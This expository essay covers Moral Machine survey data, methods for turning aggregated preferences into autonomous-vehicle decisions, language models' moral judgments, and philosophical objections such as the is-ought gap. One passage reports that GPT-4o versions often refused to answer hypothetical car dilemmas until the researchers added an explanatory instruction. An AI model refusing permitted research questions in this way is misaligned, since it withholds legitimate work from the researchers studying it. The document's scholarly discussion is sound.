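| Preference | Moral Machine dilemmas | Moral Machine sliders | Bigman and Gray, with equality allowed | Virtual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives | Strong | Strong | Most common answer | Strong |
| Humans over animals | Strong | Strong | – | Strong |
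| The young | Strong | Strong | About 80% chose equality | Strong, but weaker under severe time pressure |
| People who obey the law | Moderate | Strong | Equality in the first study, but 53.1% for the law-abiding in the second | – |
| Higher social status | Present | Equality | Equality | – |
| The fit | Weak | Equality | Equality | – |
| Women | Weak | Equality | Equality | Moderate |

Only the preference for saving more lives appears under all four methods. The preference for humans over animals appears wherever researchers tested it, and hardly anyone disputes it. People still prefer to spare the young when they steer instead of clicking on a choice, but not when a written question offers equal treatment as an option. Support for sparing the law-abiding depends on how the alternative is worded. The preferences for women, the fit and people of higher status are the least reliable, since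 people drop them when they can ask for equality directly.

Survey results differ on whether the car should favour its passengers when equal numbers of passengers and pedestrians are at risk. Moral Machine users slightly preferred to save pedestrians, while most of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents opposed killing a passenger to save one pedestrian, and most of the Czech respondents would have let the pedestrian die. Moral Machine users saw the scene from above, and the pedestrians often had a green light, while the Czech pedestrian had stepped out in front of the car. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

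The gap between the car people approve of and the car they would buy appeared both when they rated how likely they were to buy and when they divided up points. Both tests came from the same team and involved imaginary purchases. Robotaxi companies could now run a better test by telling some passengers how the car divides danger between passengers and a cyclist, then checking whether those they told book another ride.

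## How can survey answers be turned into a machine's decisions?

A real crash would probably match none of the Moral Machine's dilemmas exactly. A car that followed the survey would need a way to predict what people would choose in a new case from their answers in old ones, and a way to combine the views of people who disagree. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), who included some of the Moral Machine's creators, made the first large attempt at both in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*.

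### A model of every voter

They started with 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made on the website, and built a decision procedure with four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Use those choices to estimate how much weight the voter gives to each feature of an outcome.
3. Average the weights of all the voters.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, score each available outcome with the average weights and pick the highest.

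The car would use the last step only if it had no technical solution and the law didn't settle the matter. The averaging happens in advance because a car with a split second to act can't consult 1.3 million models.

The system describes an outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty of them count the characters of each type, such as girls, male athletes or dogs. The other three record the total number of characters, whether they are inside the car, and whether they are crossing legally. A voter has a weight for each feature, and β stands for the whole list of weights. The chance that the voter prefers outcome X to outcome Z is

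P(X preferred to Z) = Φ(β · (X − Z))

The formula multiplies the difference between the outcomes on each feature by the voter's weight for that feature, then adds up the results. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 1 gives 84%, and a total of −1 gives 16%. A voter with large weights would therefore almost always make the same choice if shown the same outcomes again, while a voter with tiny weights would choose nearly at random. For each voter, the software looks for the β that makes their actual choices most probable.

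Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule doesn't matter once there is a single list of average weights, even though different rules often pick different winners from the same votes. They treat the average weights as describing an imaginary electorate whose members rank the outcomes as the formula predicts. If X has a higher score than Y, any ranking with X above Y is at least as common in that electorate as the same ranking with the two swapped. The highest-scoring outcome therefore wins, or at least ties, under every common voting rule.

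Using the average weights also avoids a familiar problem in voting, where removing losing options can change the winner, because an outcome's score doesn't depend on what else is available. Under the Borda count, by contrast, an option earns a point from each voter for every option ranked below it. Suppose half the voters rank five manoeuvres A, B, C, D, E and the other half rank them D, E, A, B, C. For each pair of voters, one from each half, A gets 6 points and D gets 5, so A wins. If B and C become impossible, D wins with 3 points to A's 2, although neither B nor C would have won.

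These guarantees are about the imaginary electorate, though, and it may not vote as the real one would.

### Two voters against one

Suppose a car can save either two people who are crossing against the signal (outcome X) or one person who is crossing legally (outcome Y). X saves one more life than Y but one fewer legal crosser. The electorate is three invented voters, Ruth, Omar and Lena.

| | Weight on lives | Weight on legal crossing | Score of X minus score of Y | Chance of choosing X |
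|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 54% |
| Omar | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 54% |
| Lena | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 21% |
| Average weights | 0.23 | 0.43 | −0.2 | 42% |

X would win an ordinary vote by two to one, but Y wins under the average weights because Lena's preference for Y is eight times as strong as Ruth's or Omar's preference for X.

Averaging gives more influence to voters with larger weights, and the weights measure how consistently a person's clicks follow a pattern. A voter who applies one crude rule without exception therefore gets more influence than one who agonises over each case and comes down on different sides, and it's hard to see why anyone would want that. Unequal influence can be reasonable, since people often think that one person who cares a lot should prevail over two who hardly mind, but these weights don't measure how much anyone cares.

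Having so few answers from each voter makes this worse. The average voter made about 14 choices, but the model has 23 weights to estimate, so some set of weights will often match all of the voter's choices. Doubling those weights improves the fit, and doubling them again improves it further. The answers alone therefore can't determine how large the weights should be, even though the size of the weights determines how much the voter counts.

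### What the 98.2% measures

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the system on 3,000 dilemmas, comparing the choice made by the average weights with the winner of a Borda count among the 1.3 million individual models. They report that the two matched 98.2% of the time when the car had two options and 95.1% when it had ten. Replacing all the individual lists of weights with one average list therefore changed very few decisions.

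The test doesn't show that the individual models match the individual people. The team says it couldn't test this on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows what those 1.3 million people would choose together in a new case. The test would also miss what happened to Ruth and Omar. Their models each choose X 54% of the time and Lena's chooses it 21% of the time, so X gets 43% support across the three. Together, the individual models therefore pick Y too, and the test would count Y as correct.

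The team checked the individual models on simulated voters, whose true weights it knew. The table shows how often the estimated weights of 20 simulated voters produced the same winner out of five options as their true weights did.

| Choices per voter | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84.3% | 74.6% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 88.2% |

The Moral Machine has more features than either simulation and less than half the choices per voter of the top row. It has far more voters, though, and random errors tend to cancel out across many voters. In the simulation with 10 features, doubling the number of voters to 40 raised the figure for 30 choices from 84.3% to 89.3%. But errors that most voters share, such as misreading the same picture, don't cancel out however many people vote.

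The approach looks better when the voters know the subject. Some of the same researchers applied it to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A model based on a volunteer's 100 careful answers can match that person's real view much more closely than one based on a stranger's single visit to a website.

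### How much say a minority gets

Lena got her way because her weights were large. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, remove this effect by giving every voter weights of the same overall size. They imagine a majority and a minority, each made up of voters with identical weights, and ask how often the minority wins when the two groups disagree.

They find that it prevails less often than its share of the population would suggest, and that the shortfall grows as the groups differ more. The figures below come from their formula, which assumes that every kind of dilemma is equally likely.

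| Minority's share of the population | Disputes it wins if the groups disagree on a third of all choices | On two-thirds | On five-sixths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 12% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 21% | 13% |
| 40% | 39% | 34% | 26% |

A minority with mildly unusual views wins nearly its proportional share of disputes, but one with very different views loses most of its influence because its weights partly cancel the majority's, and what remains mostly reflects the majority's views. If Lena's weights had the same overall size as Ruth's and Omar's, she would win about 32% of their disputes, just under her one-third share. With the weights in the table, she wins about 56%. Y would win the case of the two jaywalkers even with equal sizes, because Ruth and Omar prefer X so narrowly.

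This assumes everyone answers honestly. If people knew their answers would control real cars, they would have a reason to exaggerate. A minority that wants more weight on legal crossing could claim to care about nothing else. But Feffer and colleagues show that whatever the minority reports, the majority can report something that moves the average back to exactly what the majority wants. If the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. No such point exists when the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed. In the table, that applies only to the 40% minority in the last column. In every other cell, strategic voting could reduce the minority's share to zero.

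Moral Machine users had no reason to answer strategically, because their answers would not control any car. The result would matter more if a government announced that it would set crash rules by survey. Car makers, cycling groups and pensioners' associations would then all have reasons to tell their members how to answer.

Feffer and colleagues consider two other ways to combine the weights. One takes the median of each weight instead of the average. The median weights of Ruth, Omar and Lena are 0.3 and 0.2, so the car would choose X. Using the median makes lying pointless for an individual, but if voters form two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The other method, random dictatorship, picks one voter at random and follows that person's weights. The car would then save the two jaywalkers two times out of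 three. Nobody gains by lying, and a minority wins in proportion to its size, but many people would dislike a car whose treatment of a pedestrian depended on a lottery among strangers. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula would be enough, and think people with conflicting values may also need to discuss them with each other.

### Learning someone's principles from eight answers

Noothigattu's team estimated each voter's weights separately. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) use what they know about other people to fill the gaps in what one person has said. They first describe the characters by 18 more abstract features, so that an answer about a female doctor is evidence about the value someone places on women and on doctors in general. They then assume that people who belong to the same group, such as a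 country, have weights scattered around a group norm:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

Here wᵢ is the list of weights for person *i*, and w_group is the group norm. Σ describes how much the weight on each feature varies within the group and which weights tend to go together. A person who gives great weight to babies probably gives great weight to pregnant women too, so an answer about one helps estimate both weights. This is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the individual weights and the group norm together, using each to improve the estimate of the other.

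An invented example with one weight shows what the model does with an unusual person. Suppose the group norm for sparing the young is 1.0, with a variance of 0.25 between members. One user's few answers point to a weight of −0.5, meaning that she tends to spare the old, but with so few answers this estimate has a variance of 1. The model gives each number an influence equal to one divided by its variance, so its estimate of her weight is

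(4 × 1.0 + 1 × (−0.5)) / 5 = 0.7

and it predicts that she will favour the young. If she gave eight times as many answers and they pointed the same way, the estimate would fall to 0.

This borrowing improves predictions for most people. Kim and colleagues took 10,000 Moral Machine users, gave the model the first eight answers from some of them, and had it predict the other five. The predictions improved as the number of people in the group rose from 4 to 128. A version that treated users as unrelated didn't improve, because it couldn't learn from other people's answers. Although the model wasn't built to predict response times, people in a group of 1,727 American users generally took longer over the dilemmas in which it put the odds close to even, which suggests that it identifies cases people find hard.

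The drawback is that the model treats dissenters as more conventional than they are until they have answered many questions. Its predictions also depend on which group the researchers assign someone to. If they put the woman in the example into a group of people who mostly spare the old, the same answers would lead to a different prediction. Kim's team doesn't propose a way to combine everyone's weights, and sees the voting system as a natural complement. The team's model would give that system better estimates, but the averaging would still affect Lena, Ruth and Omar in the same way.

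### One network for everybody

Both of those systems build a model of each voter, but Delphi, a language model introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), does not. It learned from 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, drawn from existing collections. The judgments came from crowdworkers, most of whom were educated people in the United States, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

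Sparks objects that such a system only predicts people's verdicts. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi project, makes a similar objection. It argues that the model's answers could at best match a poll of the same population, though the model's name, which refers to an oracle, suggests much more.

Training of this kind can also override minority views. Suppose 70 out of 100 crowdworkers would call an act rude and 30 would call it fine. A perfectly trained model would give the two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%. If it then states only the more likely answer, it disregards the 30 people's view in this case and every similar one. The system can therefore end up applying strict majority rule, even though nobody designed it as an election.

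Since Delphi, researchers have continued to train models directly on survey answers. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a tiny network on Moral Machine choices. It has about 104,000 adjustable numbers and correctly predicts the choice in 77% of dilemmas that were not in its training data. That may be close to the highest accuracy such a network can reach, because it receives no information about who is answering. If three in four users spare the young and the rest spare the elderly, the best it can do is always predict "young", which will be wrong a quarter of the time however long it is trained.

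The network is small enough to examine, and the researchers measured how much the presence of one type of character changes the predicted chance that users prefer an outcome.

| Character present | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +12 |
| Baby in a pushchair | +11 |
| Girl | +9 |
| Boy | +8 |
| Homeless person | −4 |
| Cat | −5 |
| Elderly woman | −6 |
| Criminal | −10 |

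The result for homeless people shows how much depends on which answers engineers use. The network learned from the dilemmas and marked people down for being homeless. A network trained on the Moral Machine's sliders, where users preferred to treat people equally regardless of status, might not have. Goel and colleagues suggest that engineers could find and suppress the part of the network responsible for an unwanted bias. The engineers would have to decide which of the public's preferences count as biases.

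Goel and colleagues have shown that predicting these choices doesn't require a large model. They also conclude that moral competence doesn't require one, but their result doesn't establish that. The network receives a list of characters and no information about why a pregnant woman's life might matter, so its success is at most moral performance.

### Language models on the same dilemmas

Researchers can put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to general-purpose language models, although nobody trained the models to answer them. In an early experiment from 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto found that models often shared people's preferences but exaggerated them. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the models' preferences as almost deterministic, whereas people's were more graded. A later study of 52 models found that the larger ones came closer to people's average preferences.

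Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, extends this to 75 model versions, the largest with around a trillion parameters. Most answered 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto used the answers to calculate the same nine effects that the Moral Machine team had calculated for people. He then measured the distance between a model and people by squaring the differences between their nine effects, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum.

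The distance *D* shrinks as the size *S* grows, roughly according to

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounts for only half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, and the reasoning helped small models most. Newer models were no closer than older ones once he had allowed for size and family, but nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so he could have missed a slow trend. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates, because their makers don't publish them.

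The distance is an awkward measure of moral agreement because it ignores the direction of a difference. People's effect for age was 0.49. A model with an effect of 0.98 and a model with an effect of 0 would be equally far from people, although the first nearly always sacrifices the elderly and the second ignores age. That difference would surely matter to someone choosing software for a car. Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether a smaller distance means better judgment in practice, and that the human averages come mostly from people in Western countries.

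It isn't clear that a car should aim for a distance of zero. A car could match people's effect for age by sparing the young in three out of four crashes and the elderly in the rest, which is close to random dictatorship. If the car always did what most people prefer, its effect would be 1, which is far from human by this measure. When the public is divided, we would expect a machine that always gives the majority's answer to show the exaggeration that Takemoto found in 2024.

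### Training a model on a chosen preference

All of these methods start from what people said. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025, revised February 2026) instead starts from an economic formula and uses survey answers only for comparison. The researchers trained two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, each on just 400 worked examples of a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate.

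One version learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned to maximise

(1 − κ) × (own payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the other player acted the same way)

The second term is a rough version of Kant's idea that one should act only on principles that everyone could follow. The researchers set κ at 0.5, so the two terms count equally. In a simplified version of one of their games, a player whose partner cooperates gets 81 for cooperating and 90 for cheating. If both cheat, each gets 38. A self-interested player whose partner cooperates will therefore cheat. For the moral player, cooperating is worth 81 and cheating only 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 38 = 64, so it cooperates.

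This training included no car dilemmas for either version. The researchers then gave both versions, and ordinary GPT-4o, questions from two of Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's surveys. The models often refused to answer, so the researchers had to add an instruction explaining that the scenarios were hypothetical. All three models always answered that a car should kill its one passenger to save ten pedestrians, compared with only 74% to 79% of people. The models' answers differed much more on which car they would buy if they might be riding in it with a companion when it met 20 pedestrians. The table gives average willingness to buy on a scale from 0 to 100. The human figures for the life-saving car are approximate because the researchers read them off a graph.

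| Car and companion | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, with a relative | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| Saves the most lives, with a co-worker | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |
| Protects its passengers, with a relative | 14 | 0 | 7 | 46 |
| Protects its passengers, with a co-worker | 21 | 1 | 2 | 41 |

None of the models matched people's preference for buying the protective car. The moral version gave nearly the same answers for a relative as for a co-worker, which fits a principle that treats everyone alike. But ordinary GPT-4o's answers differed only slightly more between the two, so the training may not explain much of this consistency.

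The self-interested version showed almost no interest in the protective car and was very willing to buy a car that would kill it along with a co-worker. A self-interested buyer should want the protective car whoever is in the next seat, because the buyer is in the car too. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' view that the version behaved as their theory predicts, which they base on its being less willing to buy the life-saving car when a relative was on board. They suspect that OpenAI's safety training pushed all the models towards answers that minimise harm, and 400 examples about payoffs in a game may not have been enough to change that.

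The average of 20 for the self-interested version is also misleading. The answers had a standard deviation of 40. With an average of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, a spread that wide is possible only if practically every answer was 0 or 100. So when asked the same question 200 times, the model completely rejected the life-saving car about 160 times and was certain to buy it about 40 times.

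## Can people's preferences tell a machine what is right?

Engineers can turn survey answers into decisions in several ways, but someone still has to show that a car ought to make those decisions. Moral Machine users spared the young about three times in four. An engineer might reason from this as follows:

1. Most people prefer that a car spare the young.
2. So a car ought to spare the young.

A conclusion about what a car ought to do doesn't follow from a premise that only describes people. The argument becomes valid if the engineer adds that a car ought to do what most people prefer. But that is a moral claim, and a survey can't establish it. If she asked people whether cars ought to follow the majority and 90% said yes, she would have one more fact about people and would still need a reason to act on it.

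Philosophers call this the is–ought gap and trace it to Hume. The gap doesn't settle whether the majority is right about the young. Facts about preferences can still matter, as long as somebody states and defends the moral premise that makes them matter.

### Kim, Donaldson and Hooker on the missing premise

Hooker and Kim, whose generalization principle tests whether everyone could act on the same reasons, worked with the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson to raise this objection against AI designers. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) illustrates the mistake with the inference "Few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical." The three researchers think designers who train machines purely on human behaviour risk making the same mistake in a less obvious form.

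A designer could supply the missing premise by declaring that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people. Kim and colleagues find this unacceptable, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson later concede in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021) that such a premise would repair the logic, but they ask what facts could justify it.

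Designers can also choose which people the machine observes. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did, and if it had learned on a crowded New York street, it might have become a "demon wheelchair". A designer who avoids training it there has already decided which behavior is good, so the wheelchair learns her standard, which she still has to justify.

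Kim and colleagues accept that there is no fallacy in using a statistical model of Moral Machine answers only to summarise what a culture prefers. They object to using it to make a car moral. Suppose a culture values members of an ethnic minority less than other people. The survey's designers could answer that they left race out of the scenarios. Kim and colleagues reply that leaving it out was an ethical choice, which makes the result bad anthropology, because it hides a common bias, and bad ethics, because nobody has examined the remaining preferences. The designers excluded race using a moral standard that didn't come from the survey, and they could have applied the same standard to gender and social status.

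The voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues picks the outcome with the highest average score, but this does not make it utilitarian in Bentham's sense. For Bentham, utility is something good in itself, such as happiness, while the system's scores summarise people's choices, which may come from prejudice. If a user spares an executive and sacrifices a homeless man, the software scores the executive higher, but we learn nothing about which man had more happiness ahead of him. Noothigattu's team claims only that its system makes "credible" decisions and, as Kim and colleagues point out, never equates these with ethical ones.

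*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) finds that benchmarks can make the same substitution. A researcher who scores an algorithm by how closely it matches the average Moral Machine answer is using survey data as a proxy for moral facts. The criticism would also apply to Takemoto's measure of the distance between language models and people if anyone took a shorter distance to mean that a model is more ethical.

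### Harris's four steps

The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project. Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, reconstructs the argument that he takes the survey's authors to be making:

1. Find out what "public morality" would prefer to happen.
2. Claim on this basis that the public accepts these preferences, and persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions.
3. Presume that this agreement gives the preferences a moral licence.
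4. Infer permission to program cars to spare or condemn people outside them when those people's deaths would save the car and its occupants.

Harris argues that the experiment fails at every step. The is–ought gap arises at the third step. Agreement can make an act permissible when it comes from the person who bears the risk, as when a patient consents to an operation. But even a million strangers can't consent for the pedestrian in the road, who may never have heard of the website.

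Harris also calls the survey's assumptions about the law reckless. He discusses *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy so that they and a companion could eat. The killing kept three men alive, but the court did not accept that as a defence. Harris also cites a case from 2000 in which judges accepted necessity as a defence for an operation to separate conjoined twins, but said their ruling applied to that case alone. A public preference for saving more lives, however strong, wouldn't settle how a court would rule when a car kills someone to do so.

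Harris's reconstruction isn't entirely fair. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, members of the Moral Machine team deny that what is popular is always right and say that engineers should not code the survey's results into cars. The fourth step also fits the data badly, because users slightly preferred saving pedestrians to saving passengers. But Noothigattu's voting system, which some of the same researchers helped to build, would use the averaged answers to decide whenever engineering and the law didn't. Anyone who installed it without further argument would be relying on something close to Harris's third step.

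### What the public will accept

The Moral Machine team wants the survey to inform policymakers, who need to know how people will react to a rule. Even a rule that every ethicist approved of would save nobody if people refused to ride in the cars that followed it. Behavioral Scientist gives the example of Germany's ethics commission, whose experts rejected any distinction by age, although Moral Machine users favoured children over the elderly. The experts don't have to change their minds because of this result, but the government can prepare to explain the rule to parents who object to it.

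The team also suggests using public preferences to break ties between experts. The German commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries and prohibited offsetting victims against one another. The team thinks these recommendations contradict each other, and that officials might use public preferences to choose between them.

This argument crosses the is–ought gap legitimately because almost everybody accepts its moral premise that, other things equal, delaying a technology that saves lives is bad. But the argument doesn't make the preferences themselves right. If people boycotted any car that didn't favour their own ethnic group, the boycott would cost lives, but favouring their group would still be wrong.

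An official who wants to predict sales or bookings of autonomous vehicles should study those directly rather than infer them from moral judgements. Users of the Moral Machine judged what a car should do, and they could answer without considering whether they would get into one. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people were reluctant to buy the car they approved of.

### Who should have a say

A second reply appeals to democracy. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out that in a liberal democracy the legitimacy of a policy depends on whether the public helped shape it. They accept that an unpopular law can be legitimate if elected representatives pass it. But they count public support as a reason for a policy while officials are still choosing one, though other reasons may outweigh it.

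The moral premise here is that people who have to live with a rule should have some say in it. Having a say gives the rule authority but doesn't make it correct. A council can legitimately set a foolish speed limit, and drivers should normally obey it while they campaign for a better one.

But a website survey falls well short of an election. Nobody decided who was entitled to answer the Moral Machine, nobody told users that their answers would bind anyone, and the elderly had no campaign in which to argue against the result. Democracies also use rights to limit what a majority can do to everyone else. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that basing a machine's ethics on people's moral intuitions could lead to relativism or systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. The averaging of voters' weights described earlier also gives an unusual minority little protection. A referendum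 would fix some of these defects, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, object that referendums often produce coarse results that hide people's reasons.

Each owner could have a say over their own car instead. *What should AI see?* describes Millar's argument about the tunnel problem, in which a child runs in front of a tunnel and either the child or the car's passenger must die. Millar thinks the engineer or manufacturer shouldn't make this choice. Leaving it to the passenger is attractive if she wants to give up her own life, but if she chooses to save herself, she decides for the child as well. Savulescu and colleagues expect that owners would program their cars to protect their families and people like themselves, which would leave everyone worse off than a common rule would.

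### Are shared judgments evidence?

The most ambitious reply is that widely shared judgments are evidence of what is right. Savulescu and colleagues argue that most moral theories, and perhaps all, depend somewhere on intuitions about cases. A designer who ignores the public's intuitions therefore relies on those of a few philosophers. Savulescu and colleagues call this "the tyranny of the unusual few", since these philosophers may lead unusual lives, and their answers also change with the wording of a question. They give more weight to a judgment shared across many cultures, provided nobody has shown it to be biased.

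Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, would rather disregard all particular moral judgments, because he thinks they probably come from discarded religions and from customs that once helped a group survive. Past majorities have shared terrible views, which supports part of his case. Savulescu and colleagues accept this and say that an intuition stops being evidence once someone traces it to prejudice, though people who hold a prejudice often can't trace their intuitions to it.

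A result published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 helps to show when asking more people is useful. If 101 people judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Collecting more answers therefore makes the majority more reliable only if people tend to judge that sort of question well, and it helps less if they all absorbed the same mistake. We can't tell from the forty million decisions on the Moral Machine whether people tend to judge its dilemmas well or share a mistake about them.

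Kim and colleagues raise a related objection to learning from experts. Anderson and Anderson trained a program on the verdicts of professional ethicists, perhaps assuming that experts' intuitions usually conform to valid principles. Kim and colleagues argue that we can't check this assumption until we have identified the principles in some other way, and then we may as well use them directly. They believe the logic of action supplies such principles without appeal to intuition.

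But they may still need intuitions. As shown earlier, the generalization principle lets a car squeeze past a cyclist to save its passenger six seconds. Most people would count this against the principle, and would therefore be treating their judgment about the cyclist as evidence. If one person's considered judgment can count as evidence, it is hard to see why a judgment that almost everyone shares should not.

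### A principle supplies the test and a survey supplies the facts

Kim and colleagues do give surveys a role. In their hybrid method, a designer applies an ethical principle to an action plan to get a "test proposition", a statement that must be true if the plan is ethical. She then checks by observation whether it is true. In the ambulance case, she could ask drivers whether they would keep making way if every ambulance used its siren on every trip. Their answers would help her predict what drivers would do, without her having to ask them whether misusing a siren is wrong.

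Their best driving example concerns a car on a side street that wants to join a busy main road. In some places, drivers think it wrong to pull out without waiting for a gap. In others they expect it and make room. Kim and colleagues apply a utilitarian principle, which a plan satisfies only if the designer can rationally believe that

*u*(*C*, *A*) ≥ *u*(*C*, *A*′) for every *A*′

Here *C* stands for the circumstances, *A* for pulling out, and *u* for the total expected benefit to everyone affected. *A*′ can be any available alternative that passes the other two tests, generalization and respect for other people's autonomy.

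Some invented numbers show what a survey adds. Suppose that waiting costs 10 seconds, that pulling out costs other drivers 3 seconds of braking, and that the designer treats a collision as being as bad as 100,000 seconds of delay. The chance of a collision is 1 in 100,000 if the oncoming driver expects the car to pull out, and 1 in 5,000 if not. A collision therefore adds an expected cost of 1 second or 20 seconds. If *s* is the share of drivers who expect the manoeuvre, the total cost of pulling out is

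3 + *s* + 20(1 − *s*) = 23 − 19*s*

| Share who expect it, according to a survey | Cost of pulling out (s) | Cost of waiting (s) | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.2 | 10 | Wait |
| 60% | 11.6 | 10 | Wait |
| 90% | 5.9 | 10 | Pull out |

The same principle can require different actions in different towns because the facts differ. In the town where 60% of drivers expect the manoeuvre, the car would pull out under a majority vote, but under the principle it should wait, because the share needs to exceed about 68%. If the designer counted a collision as twice as bad, the share would need to exceed 87%. A survey of what drivers expect doesn't measure how bad a collision is, so she needs a separate argument for the value she assigns to it.

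She also has to ask specifically about driverless cars. Kim and colleagues note that people may expect machines to follow different norms from humans, so a town that makes room for pushy human drivers may not do the same for a driverless car.

In another example from Kim and colleagues, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another driver follows close behind. If the car doesn't brake, it is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, which would interfere with the pedestrian's plans. If it brakes, the driver behind might still avoid a crash. Respect for autonomy therefore requires braking. Because this answer depends on the physics rather than on opinion, they see little point in polling drivers.

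Braking is surely right in the ordinary case, but Kim and colleagues' reasoning for it is too crude. They say that braking passes the test even if the driver behind is unlikely to be safe. By that logic, the car would have to brake even if doing so had a 99% chance of killing five people in the vehicle behind, because it would be possible that they all survived. The test also seems to forbid both options when someone is certain to die whatever the car does, as in the Moral Machine. Kim and colleagues say they don't try to defend their principles in full, and their method doesn't depend on these particular ones. A designer could keep the division of labour and use a principle that takes account of probabilities.

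### Savulescu and colleagues' collective reflective equilibrium

Kim and colleagues never use surveys to test the principles, but Savulescu and colleagues give public judgments a larger role. They start from reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls developed from 1951 onwards. Someone using it compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and revises whichever seems less secure, until they fit together. If a principle implies that cars may squeeze past cyclists, and she judges that this is wrong, she might give up the principle or, on reflection, change her judgment.

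Their collective version, which they call CREP, uses the judgments of the public instead of one person's. Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019), in *From public preferences to ethical policy*, had already proposed that preferences should influence the design of cars only after screening for bias, and only as far as they match major ethical theories. The full procedure goes as follows:

- Researchers screen the data. They check that the sample represents the population, that people understood the question and had time to think, and that the answers don't depend on wording or mood.
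- Where possible, researchers compare what people say with what they do. Fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who get the diagnosis do.
- Citizens' juries discuss the issue, where this is feasible.
- Policymakers, with help from ethicists, lawyers and other experts, check how well each preference fits the main moral theories. The more theories support it, the stronger its claim to shape policy.

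CREP is meant to find a policy that people with different theories can accept, not to settle which theory is correct, as Rawls's method is.

Savulescu and colleagues try this out with three theories: Kantianism, utilitarianism and contractualism. The Kantian view forbids trading some people's rights against other people's good, and they take Germany's guidelines as an example. Contractualism asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash. If a car can save either five people or one, someone who is equally likely to be any of the six has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the car saves the five. Their chance is one in two if it tosses a coin.

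| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | What CREP does with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against, if read strictly | For | For | Keeps it |
| Save the young | Against | For | For, at least when the age gap is large | Leaves it open |
| Save non-disabled people | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for very severe disabilities | Leaves it open |
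| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Discards it |

CREP would also discard preferences for one's own ethnic or religious group, which the Moral Machine didn't test, because no reasonable theory supports them. It would keep the preference for saving more people, despite the strict Kantian objection. In another study, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives rather than toss a coin to decide between saving five and saving one. When choosing between two infants, participants in that study mostly saved the one who would live much longer, but tended to toss a coin when the life expectancies were 40 and 41 years. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that age should perhaps count only when the difference is large.

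"Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice" (CREP) screens the Moral Machine's data too leniently. It concludes that the data reveal genuine global preferences, partly because users' answers differed little by age, sex or politics and because pictures and written descriptions produced the same results. But Bigman and Gray's results suggest that the preference for the young depends on how people are asked. By CREP's own standard, that preference needs better data before anyone compares it with a theory.

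Screening for bias also takes moral judgment. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a vehicle decision module trained on the preferences of two raters from a college, neither of whom had studied ethics. The module learned their omission bias, a tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. A utilitarian would want to screen that out. But Germany's commission forbids a car to change course and sacrifice an uninvolved person, so a Kantian might say the raters had noticed a real moral difference. Whoever cleans the data has to take a side, or at least leave the disputed judgment in for the policymakers to discuss.

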